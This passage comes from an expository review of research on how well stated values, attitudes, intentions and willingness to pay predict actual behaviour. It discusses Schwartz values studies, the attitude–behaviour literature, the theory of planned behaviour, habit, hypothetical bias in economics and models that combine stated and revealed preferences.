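Values were more closely related to votes among people who were likely to know what the parties stood for. Each extra point on the universalism scale went with voting for a party 0.38 standard deviations further left among voters with a degree, and about 0.26 among those without one. Security, tradition and conformity were also more strongly linked to voting for traditional parties where the party made cultural issues prominent. But the link between universalism and voting further left was weaker where the party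 emphasised economic issues, the opposite of what Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen had predicted.

People in this survey stated their values after they had voted, so none of these figures is a forecast. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen point out that the vote could have influenced the values. Someone who votes for a party because its leader has a pleasant voice may come to care about the environment after hearing a lot about it from that party. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen also did not account for earlier votes. Anyone forecasting the next election would start with how people voted last time, and the survey does not show whether knowing their values would improve that forecast.

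### People who care a great deal

Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that a value is more informative about behaviour at some levels of importance than at others, which a single correlation for a whole sample cannot show. They used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely a value and a behaviour go together at different points in the range of importance, such as among people who rate tradition unusually highly. The correlations were stronger at the top of the range and weaker at the bottom. This pattern held for acts chosen to express a value and for behaviour that circumstances tightly constrain, such as the share of their spending that goes to clothes and shoes.

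In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024) followed between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults and found the same pattern one year and two years after people had stated their values. The pattern also held when they compared charitable donations with tradition and universalism. Among people near the 90th percentile for the importance they gave tradition, that value correlated with behaviour at 0.63 after one year and 0.66 after two, according to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, which Lake also drafted. These figures cover only one part of the range of importance, and tradition is one of the values most closely tied to behaviour, so they are not comparable with an ordinary correlation across all respondents.

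If the pattern is general, a forecaster learns more from Maria's statement that helping is among the most important things in her life than from a colleague's statement that it matters little to him. This may be because behaviour varies less among people who don't care about a value. For example, people who don't care about religious tradition mostly never go to services, so there is little variation for their answers to correlate with. Among those who do care, some go every week and others only at Christmas. If this explanation is right, a forecaster can still predict the behaviour of indifferent people very well, but knowing exactly how indifferent they are doesn't improve the prediction.

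### Do values add to traits?

Psychologists can also describe people by their traits, most often the "Big Five" (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness or intellect). Skimina and colleagues borrowed their method from research on traits. In one of the trait studies they describe, Elleman and colleagues picked the ten everyday acts, out of 200, that were most closely related to each trait. The average correlation for those ten ranged from 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion. These correlations are also modest, considering that the acts were picked for having the strongest ones.

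Values and traits seem to be different things. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* found that people's more important values change less over time than their less important ones, while traits are about equally stable whatever a person's score, or slightly less stable at extreme scores. A person's most important values may be as stable as traits. For a forecast several years ahead, it is probably safer to rely on a person's most important values than on how they rank the rest.

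Values may add little to a forecast that already uses traits, even though values and traits are different. A trait questionnaire asks people how they generally behave, so the answers already roughly summarise their past behaviour. Separate correlations of values and traits with behaviour can't show whether values improve the forecast, however similar those correlations are.

### Why the links are often weak

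Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide part of the influence of values. Almost everyone keeps promises to friends, because friends expect it and get angry otherwise. People who care little about benevolence therefore behave much like those who care a lot. Few people are under pressure to go parachuting, so the people who do it are mostly those who want to. This explanation fits the order of the ten values quite well. It also fits a study of schoolchildren by Benish-Weisman and colleagues, in which values affected the matching behaviour at school. The exceptions were benevolence and universalism, because teachers expect every child to be kind.

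The explanation gives more support to the claim that values cause behaviour than to the claim that they help predict it. If norms make everyone act alike, a forecaster can predict the act from the norm without asking about values. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing the same act with and without pressure from the norm, such as gifts in a staff-room collection and gifts that nobody sees. If the explanation is right, the link with values should be stronger for the unseen gifts.

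Another reason is that people can do the same thing to serve opposite values. Suppose Maria joins the board of the food bank to help people, and a local businessman joins it for the influence. She is acting on universalism and he is acting on power, which are on opposite sides of the circle. Across many such people, the two patterns cancel out and neither value correlates with joining. Skimina and colleagues take this idea from Lönnqvist and others, who call such behaviour value-ambivalent. The correlation in a survey can therefore be near zero even when values matter to every person in it. A forecaster could recover some of the lost information by asking people which of their values they think board membership would serve.

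Values are also abstract, and people may rely on them mainly when they think abstractly. In four experiments reported in *When values matter*, Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues (2009) asked people what they would do in imagined situations. People's values predicted their intentions better when the situation was in the distant future than when it was close. In one experiment, practical matters such as how easy the act would be predicted near-future intentions better than values did. In *Manipulating the odds*, Rixom and Mishra encouraged some participants to think abstractly. Those participants behaved more honestly than people who were thinking concretely, but less honestly when a lie would bring money to charity. Rixom and Mishra interpret this as abstract thinking strengthening whichever value was at stake, though they assumed that people held these values.

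Eyal and colleagues measured intentions rather than behaviour, which limits what a forecaster can conclude. Maria may decide in January, in line with her values, to volunteer next December. When December comes, she has to consider the cold Saturday morning and the long bus ride. If such practical matters dominate when the time comes, her values should predict her plans better than they predict her actions. The Australian results are consistent with this, even though one or two years passed between the questionnaire and the behaviour, because those people were not planning the behaviour that far ahead.

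In a Karlstad University press release, *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026), doctoral student Jonas Hjalmar Blom describes an experiment in which just over 1,000 people wrote about a day in their future. Those who imagined a day far ahead lived more in line with their values than those who imagined one a few weeks away. If that is right, the strength of the link between values and behaviour depends partly on what people have recently been thinking about.

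For plans far in the future, it may also matter whether researchers ask about present or future values. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* compared how well people's present values and the values they expected to hold later predicted their intentions for the future. Expected values predicted intentions to seek novelty and independence, and present values did not. The reverse was true for tradition, conformity and security. Neither clearly predicted intentions related to helping and concern for others. Expected values did weakly predict helping intentions when the researchers scored each value relative to the person's own average, but a result that depends on the scoring method is a poor basis for forecasts.

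### Taking earlier behaviour into account

Almost all of these results are correlations between values and behaviour that do not account for what the same people had done before. This applies to Bardi and Schwartz, Skimina and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and the Australian figures. Hanel and colleagues compared questionnaires only with each other. None of these studies therefore shows that stated values predict behaviour better than past behaviour does.

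The high figures for tradition show how much this matters. Suppose a value has an ordinary correlation of 0.63 with religious observance both this year and next, and this year's observance correlates with next year's at 0.8. (The 0.8 is invented, but many people keep the same holidays every year.) This year's observance alone then explains 64 per cent of the variance in next year's. Adding the value raises this to 66.6 per cent, although the value alone would explain almost 40 per cent.

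Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, took earlier behaviour into account. They questioned 1,342 Swiss children four times, three to four months apart, starting when the children were on average just under seven years old. The children sorted twenty pictures of a character doing things, such as helping someone, by how important each was to them. Their teachers separately rated how supportive, disciplined, eager to learn and achievement-oriented each child was. This avoids the problem of one person reporting both the values and the behaviour.

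The researchers paired each of these four kinds of behaviour with one of the four broad groups of values, such as supportive behaviour with benevolence and universalism. They tested whether a child's values predicted the teacher's next rating, after allowing for earlier ratings and how each child's behaviour was already changing. They compared children with their own classmates, so a teacher's leniency could not explain the result. Values predicted later behaviour in three of the four pairs.

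Compared with a simple correlation, this is better evidence that values can improve predictions based on past behaviour. But it is not an out-of-sample test, and the effect may be too small to help a forecaster much. Behaviour may also change values. Children, for instance, may notice what they do and conclude that it must matter to them. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which a fall in aggression was associated with a later rise in concern for others. Nezlek points to research in which values led to behaviour more regularly than the reverse, though both can happen.

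The result may not carry over to adults. A seven-year-old hasn't been at school long, so the teacher's earlier ratings cover only a short period, and a child's behaviour can change quickly. Maria has been giving to charity for decades, so her stated values probably add less to a prediction based on her record.

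## Attitudes, intentions and past behaviour as rival predictors

Psychologists were comparing attitudes with behaviour decades before Schwartz published his list of values, and many of their later studies also recorded past behaviour. An attitude towards giving to the food bank is narrower than a value such as universalism, so it should be easier to connect with a particular act. For a long time, though, even attitudes seemed to predict very little of what people did.

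### From LaPiere to Wicker

In a study published in 1934, when prejudice against Asians was common in the United States, Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They went to 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later, he wrote to ask each establishment whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

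LaPiere's study has several flaws. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues repeat an objection from the 1970s that whoever answered the letter may not have served the couple. They also point out that the letter asked what the establishment would do, so it measured an intention rather than an attitude. The letter described a whole group, while the staff had met two particular people with LaPiere. The replies gave a badly wrong idea of how often Chinese guests would get a room, but almost every establishment served the couple, so behaviour varied too little to show whether owners who answered yes were more welcoming than those who answered no.

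Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that psychologists have also misread LaPiere's conclusion. He took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap he found was between people's real attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire. On this reading, his study doesn't show that attitudes fail to predict actions, but that doesn't help a forecaster who has only the answers. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010), a commentary, says that nobody could repeat the study today, but Howerton, Meltzer and Olson did something similar in 2012 with bed and breakfasts. Owners refused or ignored emails about a honeymoon more often when the man writing had a male partner, while other owners accepted every request made by telephone.

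Stephen Corey's 1937 study avoided some of these problems because it compared the attitudes and behaviour of the same people. He asked college students what they thought of cheating, then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes were almost uncorrelated with how much they cheated.

By the late 1960s, researchers had published at least 45 studies comparing stated attitudes with observed behaviour. Allan Wicker reviewed this work in 1969 and found that the correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. He doubted that people had stable attitudes that influenced both what they said and what they did. One critic replied that Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected surveys, where the links were stronger. Others suspected that people were hiding their true attitudes, so they tried disguised questions or measured sweating and pupil size. The few studies that compared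 these methods with direct questions found that direct questions predicted behaviour better.

### Matching the statement to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein offered a more successful explanation in the 1970s. Researchers had usually compared a broad attitude with a single act, such as an opinion of the church with a donation to it. But two people who think equally well of their church may express this differently, one by giving money and the other by organising a picnic. Someone's opinion of the church is therefore a weak predictor of whether she will give it money.

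Researchers can correct the mismatch by measuring more acts. In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people which of 100 religious acts they performed. Attitudes towards religion mostly predicted any one act poorly, but their correlations with the total number performed were between 0.61 and 0.71. People reported both their attitudes and their acts, which may explain some of the correlation.

The other solution is to make the statement as narrow as the act. This is specificity matching, which Ajzen and Fishbein call the principle of compatibility. The question and the behaviour should involve the same action, target, context and time. To predict whether Maria will give money to the food bank this December, a researcher should ask how she feels about making that donation, not how she feels about charities. Manstead, Proffitt and Smart, for example, asked pregnant women for their attitudes towards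 breastfeeding as opposed to bottle-feeding, and the answers correlated at 0.67 with how the women fed their babies in the first six weeks.

Breastfeeding might just be easy to predict, so better evidence comes from studies that asked about both general attitudes and attitudes towards the act, and compared how well each predicted the same behaviour. Stephen Kraus pooled eight studies that varied how closely the attitude question matched the behaviour and kept everything else the same. According to Ajzen and colleagues, attitudes towards the act correlated with behaviour at 0.54, accounting for 29 per cent of the variance, while general attitudes correlated at only 0.13, accounting for less than 2 per cent.

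Values are broader than most attitudes, so by the same argument they should predict a single act badly and a long list of related acts fairly well. A charity that wants to know about one gift can't use a forecast of a hundred acts. It can get a better forecast by asking a narrower question, but that question is no longer about values. For example, asking Maria how she feels about giving €50 to the food bank by March is close to asking her to predict whether she will give it.

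### Which attitudes predict best

Later reviews found much stronger links between attitudes and behaviour than Wicker had. Kraus (1995) pooled 88 studies in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* and concluded that attitudes substantially predict future behaviour. Attitudes were better predictors when they were held with certainty, came quickly to mind, stayed the same over time and were based on direct experience. But the correlations were also higher when people reported their own behaviour, so weaker measures of behaviour may explain some of the increase over Wicker's figures.

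*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005), the largest review, pooled 1,001 results from 797 studies. The average correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure. It was 0.30 for acts one standard deviation above average on both, so the share of variance in behaviour explained by attitudes fell from about 17 per cent to 9. This fits Bardi and Schwartz's suggestion that norms hide the influence of values.

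An experiment by Regan and Fazio shows how much direct experience can affect whether stated interest predicts behaviour. Some participants tried five types of puzzle, while others only read a description and saw solved examples. All of them said how interesting they found each type, then had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. The correlation between stated interest and what they played was just over 0.5 for those who had tried the puzzles and about 0.2 for the others. Ajzen and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Glasman and Albarracín as further evidence that direct experience is important.

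Fazio and Williams tested whether attitudes that come quickly to mind predict behaviour better. Several months before the 1984 American presidential election, they asked people about Reagan and Mondale and timed the answers. Attitudes predicted votes better among people who answered quickly than among those who hesitated.

Broad values may help keep a specific attitude stable. This idea was behind an early study by Shalom Schwartz, *Temporal Instability as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship* (1978), in which Israeli students said how strongly they would feel obliged to read to blind pupils if an institute asked them. Some answered about six months before a real institute wrote to ask for volunteers, some about three months before, and some at both times. The students had never done this work, so their answers could not simply reflect their past behaviour.

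Among the students questioned only once, the answers correlated with volunteering at 0.47 over three months and 0.13 over six. The 0.47 comes from just 51 students. In the larger group that answered twice, the three-month correlation was 0.26, so 0.47 probably overstates how well the attitude predicted volunteering.

Schwartz also compared students by how much their answers to seven questions about helping had changed between the two occasions. The specific attitude correlated with volunteering at 0.47 among students whose answers had stayed much the same, but at −0.03 among those whose answers had changed a lot. Whether the specific attitude had changed made no clear difference. In his view, people seldom have a ready-made opinion about reading to blind pupils, so they work one out from their general values and attitudes when someone asks, and again when they have to decide. The two results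 would then agree only if the underlying values had not changed. If he is right, a value can matter to a forecast even when a narrower question predicts better, because it indicates how long the narrower answer will last. But the comparison involved fewer than 141 students, and the measure of stability covered moral obligations to help, not a full set of values.

### The theory of planned behaviour

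Ajzen and Fishbein went on to develop the theory of reasoned action, in which an attitude towards an act affects behaviour by affecting the intention to perform it. The other influence on intention is the subjective norm, a person's sense of what people who matter to her want her to do. Ajzen later added perceived control, which is how easy or difficult she expects the act to be, and called the result the theory of planned behaviour.

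To apply the theory to Maria, a researcher would ask her whether giving €50 to the food bank by March would be good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant. He would also ask whether her friends and family think she should give, and how much she wants to follow their views. Finally, he would ask how easy giving would be, which measures her perceived control, and whether she intends to do it. According to the theory, her intention reflects her attitude to giving, the social pressure she feels and her perceived control, and her action follows from her intention. Perceived control can also predict the action directly, because someone who rightly expects to be short of money may fail to give despite wanting to.

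*Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites earlier reviews in which intentions explain between 18 and 23 per cent of the variance in behaviour. As with attitudes, the result depends on how the behaviour is measured. In one of these reviews, intention and perceived control together explained 31 per cent of the variance when people reported their own behaviour, and 20 per cent when researchers measured it another way. In another review, of physical activity, the corresponding figures were 26 and 12 per cent.

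The time between the question and the act matters too, mainly because people change their minds. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when they had stayed the same and at 0.27 when they had changed. A forecaster can't know in advance whether someone will change their mind, but he could ask them twice and trust the answer more if it is the same both times.

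### What happens when past behaviour enters the forecast

The comparisons so far have set attitudes and intentions against a forecast that uses no other information. In *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, Ouellette and Wood (1998) pooled 64 studies that had measured past behaviour along with attitudes. Past behaviour correlated at 0.39 with later behaviour, compared with 0.54 for intention and 0.33 for attitude, but these averages combine very different kinds of behaviour.

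They therefore separated acts that people can do daily or weekly in a steady setting from acts that come up only once or twice a year in changing circumstances. The frequent acts included wearing a seat belt and going to class or church. The rare ones included voting, giving blood and getting a flu jab. When they put both predictors into one formula, past behaviour had a weight of 0.45 and intention 0.27 for the frequent acts. For the rare acts, past behaviour had a weight of 0.12 and intention 0.62.

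These weights do not measure how much accuracy each predictor adds. Applying the two-predictor formula to the pooled correlations gives the following shares of variance explained in later behaviour.

| Forecast | Frequent acts, steady setting (8 studies) | Rare acts, changing setting (6 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour alone | 41% | 14% |
| Intention alone | 35% | 45% |
| Both | 45% | 46% |
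| Gain from adding past behaviour | 10 points | 1 point |
| Gain from adding intention | 4 points | 32 points |

The last row matters most for stated values. If Maria's values affect what she does only through her intentions, as the theory of planned behaviour implies, they can't improve a prediction based on her record more than a perfectly measured intention would. A values questionnaire could therefore add little to predictions of frequent acts. It could add much more when the act is rare, although a question about intentions would probably provide most of that improvement.

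If the same appeal arrives every December, Maria's yearly gift to charity fits neither column, because it is rare but its setting is steady. Ouellette and Wood left out the few studies with this combination, so their figures don't show which predictor would do better for her.

The averages also call for caution, because results varied within each group of studies by far more than chance would produce, and studying a few different behaviours could have changed them considerably. Most studies measured past behaviour with a single question, asked at the same time as the question about intention. That question may work less well for rare acts, since someone who can give blood only twice a year has little past behaviour to report.

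Ouellette and Wood doubt that poor measurement explains their result. They argue that if past behaviour were measured less well for rare acts, it would correlate more weakly with the other variables for those acts. Its correlation with perceived social pressure was higher for rare acts, at 0.23 against 0.07, but its correlations with attitude and intention were both lower, so this check is inconclusive.

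De Vivo and Mills (2021) report in *Laying the Foundation for Pregnancy Physical Activity Profiling* that two later reviews also found past behaviour to be a strong predictor. In a review of health behaviours by McEachan and others, adding past behaviour to the theory of planned behaviour explained another 10.9 per cent of the variance in behaviour. This figure is the gain from adding past behaviour to intention and perceived control. A forecaster who already has a good record of past behaviour needs to know how much intention would add to it, which the figure does not measure.

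In the review by Hagger and others, past behaviour had a weight of 0.55. If two people gave the same answers to the other questions but differed by one standard deviation in past behaviour, their later behaviour would differ by 0.55 standard deviations on average. Intention still had an effect once past behaviour was in the model, but a smaller one. The weight does not measure how much prediction improves when past behaviour is added to intention, or intention to past behaviour.

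De Vivo and Mills asked 82 pregnant women about exercise, and about three weeks later the women reported what exercise they had done. Intention was the strongest predictor until past exercise was added to the formula, after which neither intention nor perceived control had a clear effect of its own. The women stated both their past exercise and their intentions as days per week, which probably made the two answers more alike. Past exercise alone accounted for nearly 45 per cent of the variance in intentions. In such cases, people who are asked what they intend mostly report again what they have been doing. With so few women, though, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in prediction from intention.

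Murtagh, Rowe and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting active school travel*, gave questionnaires to 126 children aged eight and nine in Glasgow, then measured their walking to and from school with step counters worn on a belt instead of self-reports. The theory of planned behaviour explained 41 per cent of the variance in the children's intentions to walk but only 10 per cent of the variance in their steps. Adding their habits explained another 6 per cent of the variance in steps. The strongest habit measure was the habit of going by car or bus. The published correlations imply that adding this habit to intention explains about 6 percentage points more of the variance in steps, while adding intention to this habit explains about 3 points more.

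### How experience changes the link

Findings are mixed on whether people with more experience of an act follow their intentions more closely. Conner and Norman describe a review of physical activity in which the link between intention and action was stronger for people with more past activity in 4 of 14 tests, and weaker in 7. Conner and Norman explain this with research by Paschal Sheeran and others, who found that the link first strengthens with experience and then weakens.

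Suppose Maria has never volunteered and says she intends to help at the food bank every Saturday. She doesn't know how tiring the work is or how long the bus takes, so she may give up after the first morning. After a month, she knows what she is agreeing to, and her intention predicts her behaviour better. After five years, she may go out of habit. Her intention then predicts less, because she would probably go even in weeks when she felt lukewarm about it.

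A study of mostly beginners will therefore find that intentions become more informative with experience, while a study of very experienced people will find that they become less informative. A forecaster could expect intentions to be most useful for people with some experience but no settled routine. Very few studies of values have looked for a similar pattern.

### Habit, or everything that stays the same

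One explanation psychologists give for why past behaviour predicts later behaviour well is habit, which forms when people repeat an act in the same setting. Ji and Wood (2007) quote the psychologist Harry Triandis, who argued in 1977 that intention alone controls a new act, and that habit takes over once a person has learned the act well and done it many times. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in everyday life*, cite several studies in which past behaviour was the main predictor in stable settings, while intention was the main predictor for newer acts or in unstable settings.

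The other explanation is that past behaviour predicts later behaviour because its causes have not changed. Maria gave last year because she cares about the poor, has a steady salary and receives a letter every December. If all three are still true, she will give again, whether or not she has a habit. Ajzen made a similar objection in 1987, arguing that it explains nothing to say someone is on time because she tends to be punctual, since being punctual means being on time. Past behaviour is no less useful for forecasting even if, as he concluded, it has no useful place in a causal model.

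To test the second explanation, researchers can measure the supposed causes and see whether past behaviour still predicts later behaviour. Ouellette and Wood found that it usually did. Past behaviour was a statistically significant predictor in 11 of 13 studies that controlled for intention, and in all four that also controlled for attitudes and social pressure. However, most studies measured intention with a single question, so past behaviour may have picked up what that poor measure missed, as ice cream sales did in Westfall and Yarkoni's example. These controls also leave out income and the number of requests a person receives.

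Ouellette's own research measured how stable the setting was by asking 141 students in Texas what they always did before watching television and recycling. The students also reported how often they had done each over the previous six months. Three weeks later, they reported their recent behaviour in a telephone survey that seemed unrelated. Past behaviour was the only clear predictor of what students did next if they had named at least two things they always did first, while intention was the only clear predictor if they had named none.

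This is what the habit explanation predicts, but the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Only nine students had a steady routine for recycling. For television, past behaviour correlated with later viewing almost as strongly among students without a routine (0.56) as among those with one (0.59). Based on the published correlations, adding intention to past behaviour would explain another 7 per cent of the variance in viewing among students with a routine and 13 per cent among the others.

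Measuring habit directly, instead of counting past acts, should help. Murtagh and colleagues used a scale of twelve questions about how often a person does something, how automatic it is and whether it is typical of them. Walking habit had no clear correlation with the number of steps the children took. The habit of going by car or bus did correlate with steps, but an eight-year-old rarely decides whether the family drives to school, so the children's answers may have reflected their parents' working hours as much as their own habits.

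A change of setting offers a better test, provided that people's values and resources stay the same. If past behaviour predicted well before because of habit, it should predict much less well after the change, because the old triggers have gone. If it predicted well because of stable values, it should still predict what people do. In two studies that De Vivo and Mills mention, how much women walked in the second trimester of pregnancy predicted how much they walked in the third, but exercise before pregnancy did not predict exercise during it. This fits the habit explanation, but pregnancy also changes what is comfortable, what doctors advise and what a woman may think is safe. De Vivo and Mills deny that the pooled studies or Ouellette's experiment support the habit explanation. The results fit it but don't rule out the alternative.

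### Experiments that change intentions

If intentions cause actions, changing people's intentions should change what they do. Conner and Norman report that when experiments produced medium-to-large changes in intention, behaviour changed by a small-to-medium amount. Expressed as correlations, the effects on behaviour ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. In studies that measured intentions without trying to change them, the correlations between intention and behaviour were 0.40 to 0.48.

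The lower figures are compatible with the ordinary correlation between intention and behaviour being entirely causal, because the two sets of figures measure different things. The lower ones relate behaviour to whether someone was in the group whose intentions the researchers tried to change, and group membership only partly determines a person's intention. A medium-to-large change is conventionally 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, which, with two groups of equal size, gives a correlation of 0.24 to 0.37 between group and intention. If the ordinary link between intention and behaviour were entirely causal, the correlation between group and behaviour would still be only about 0.10 to 0.18, which is close to what the experiments found.

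The experiments are therefore good evidence that something in these programmes changes behaviour, and their results are about as large as we would expect if intention affects behaviour. In a review cited by De Vivo and Mills, Steinmetz and others found that programmes based on the theory of planned behaviour changed behaviour by about 0.5 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 0.75. But the experiments don't prove that intention caused all of the change. Skills training was among the methods that worked, and someone who has learned to cook may eat better even if their intention to do so is no stronger than before.

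Researchers can also make an intention more predictive without trying to strengthen it. In one study, asking women how much they would regret missing a cervical screening made their intentions a better guide to whether they attended. This worked only if the regret question came before the intention question, which suggests that the women took regret into account when they stated their intentions. A forecaster could improve a questionnaire in the same way, though the extra question may also change what people do. In Schwartz's study, students who had filled in the questionnaire were slightly more willing to volunteer than students who had not, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

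No experiment described here changed a broad value, but some changed how important one aim was compared with others, which is close to how Schwartz defines a value. Conner and Norman describe an experiment that led people to prioritise physical activity. The participants' intentions then predicted their activity better, including when researchers measured it objectively. In another study, people who prioritised one or two of their intended health behaviours did more of those and no less of the rest. These participants already intended to do the things they prioritised, so the results do not show what happens when someone starts to care about an aim that had never mattered to them.

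## Choice experiments and computer models of human choice

Stating an intention is free, but carrying it out may cost money. Economists have studied how much this matters for forecasts, because companies and governments often need to know what people would pay for something that isn't yet on sale. Economists ask people for their willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy. They often call this amount the product's "value" to that person, but it concerns one product at one moment, so it is closer to an intention than to a value such as universalism.

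### What people say they would pay

When people say they would pay €15 for something and then pay only €10, economists call the gap hypothetical bias. They usually measure it as a ratio, here 1.5. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects several competing definitions. Some researchers define the bias as the difference between hypothetical answers and real payments, and others include any error that arises because the question is hypothetical.

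Measuring the real amount takes care because buyers have a reason to name a low price. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe a lottery that removes this reason. Suppose a mug is worth €5 to Maria. She names a price, and the researcher then draws one at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she must buy the mug at the drawn price. If she names €8 and the draw is €7, she pays €7 for a mug worth €5 to her. If she names €3 and the draw is €4, she misses the chance to buy it for €4. She therefore does best by naming €5.

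The economist Peter Bohm ran one of the first comparisons, in Stockholm, and published it as *Estimating Demand for Public Goods* (1972). He invited residents to the Swedish broadcasting company and offered them a new programme by two popular comedians, which they could watch if their group's offers covered its cost. He told five groups different rules for what they would pay. One group would pay whatever they offered, which gave them a reason to offer too little. Another would pay nothing because taxpayers would cover the cost, which gave them a reason to offer too much. A sixth group only said what the programme would be worth to them. The first five groups offered between about 7 and 9 kronor on average, with no clear differences between them, and the sixth group said about 10.

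A forecaster needs to know whether a person who said 15 kronor would have paid more than a person who said 5. Bohm's main result doesn't show this because he compared the averages of different groups. If everyone overstated by a factor of three, the forecaster could divide every answer by three and predict perfectly. Hypothetical bias is harder to correct when it varies between people. If Maria and a colleague both say they would pay €30, but she would pay €25 and he would pay €5, no single correction works for both.

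### How large the bias is

List and Gallet's *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (2001) pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, found a mean ratio of stated to actual value of 2.60 but a median of 1.35. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few very large ones pulled up the mean.

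List and Gallet had found less bias when people said what they would pay for something than when they said what they would accept to give it up. Murphy and colleagues also re-examined these data and found that the difference depended on two extreme results from a single study, which had used different procedures for the hypothetical and real questions. They therefore included only studies that used the same procedure for both. List and Gallet's finding that people overstate less for private goods than for public ones remained after these checks.

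Later reviews also found overstatement, but in different amounts. Kanya (2019) covered 50 papers and warned that surveys of hypothetical and actual payments often differed in other important ways. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only consumer goods and services, which people are used to buying.

| Review | Comparisons | Ratio of stated to actual |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | From 29 studies | About 3 |
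| Murphy and colleagues | 83 from 28 studies | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Kanya | 159 from 50 papers | 1.79 for average amounts, 2.37 for percentages |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 from 77 studies | 1.21 |

Even biased statements can help predict behaviour. In Murphy and colleagues' data, a simple formula using only the stated amount explained 83 per cent of the variance in actual payments, with both amounts on a logarithmic scale. It predicts an actual payment of $3.89 for a stated $7.18, and $10.24 for a stated $26.55. Murphy and colleagues write that there is almost no bias at a stated $10, but this formula predicts a payment of about $4.90. The size of the correction therefore depends on the model.

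The 83 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because each data point is a group average and the stated amounts ranged from 8 cents to $301. It is easy to guess that people will pay more for a hunting permit than for a pint of strawberries. The figure doesn't show whether stated values predict which of two shoppers will pay more for the same strawberries.

People may also state the difference between what they would pay for two things more accurately than the total they would pay for either. In *Are Choice Experiments Incentive Compatible?*, Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder (2004) had people repeatedly choose between beef steaks of different quality or buy none. Some knew they would have to buy the steak they picked in one of the choices, drawn at random. The others, who made only hypothetical choices, overstated what they would pay for a steak, but the extra amount they would pay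 for better quality was generally not clearly different from that in the real choices. A shop could therefore use hypothetical answers to decide which steaks to stock, but not to predict how many it will sell.

Researchers disagree about how best to ask people what they would pay. In a conjoint analysis, people choose between products that differ in price and other features, and a computer finds the utilities that best fit their choices. Suppose a product has a utility of 3 before its price is counted, each euro subtracts 0.5, and buying nothing has a utility of 0.5. The person should then be willing to pay up to €5. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias in indirect methods such as conjoint analysis than in direct questions, although many marketing researchers expect conjoint analysis to be more accurate because it resembles shopping. Murphy and colleagues had found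 less bias when people made choices, but they counted a yes-or-no question about a fixed price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question.

Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 131 studies and found several ways to reduce the bias. Researchers can warn people about it beforehand, convince them that their answers will have consequences, or ask afterwards how certain they are. For example, a charity could ask people how certain they are that they would give, and count only those who say they are sure.

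### Combining stated and actual choices

Transport planners face a similar problem when a city is considering its first tram line. Records of past journeys show how people choose between bus and car, but not whether they would take a tram. Planners may also be unable to separate the effects of price and time in these records if the fastest routes are always the most expensive. A survey can include the tram and vary price and time independently, but people may answer carelessly or say they would take the tram when they wouldn't.

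Since about 1990, researchers have fitted one model to both survey answers and real choices. In the model, each trip has a utility that depends on its price, its duration and chance. The bigger the difference in utility between two trips, the larger the share of people who choose the better one. The researchers assume that people trade time against money in the same way in the survey and in real life, but they allow chance to play a larger part in one than in the other.

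In an invented example, a survey finds that each minute lowers a trip's utility by 0.04 and each euro lowers it by 0.20, so an hour is worth €12. The tram is 15 minutes faster than the bus and costs €1 more, which makes its utility 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 higher. The standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)), gives the tram 60 per cent of passengers. Records of real car and bus journeys also give €12 an hour, but real choices are less random than survey answers, so every difference in utility doubles. The tram's advantage becomes 0.8, and its predicted share rises to 69 per cent. This prediction uses the survey for information about the tram and the records to correct for how randomly people answer surveys.

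David Brownstone, David Bunch and Kenneth Train (2000) combined survey answers with purchase data in *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-Fuel Vehicles*. The survey had asked Californian households to choose between petrol, electric, methanol and natural-gas cars, and the purchase data covered the cars that households actually bought. A model fitted only to the survey gave implausible forecasts. Adding the purchases made the predictions about body types more realistic, but purchases could not show how people would react to features that no car on the market had. Combining the two sources was clearly useful, but the forecasts were judged on plausibility, which is a weaker test than a comparison with later sales.

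A better test would fit three models before a tram opens, one to the survey, one to past journeys and one to both, and compare their prediction errors once people have started using it. Smaller errors from the combined model would not show that stated values help, because passengers in the survey only choose between particular trips, and the utilities are estimated from those choices. To test stated values, a planner could also ask passengers whether they care about the environment, add their answers to the model and see whether the errors shrink further.

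### Utilities in choices between gambles

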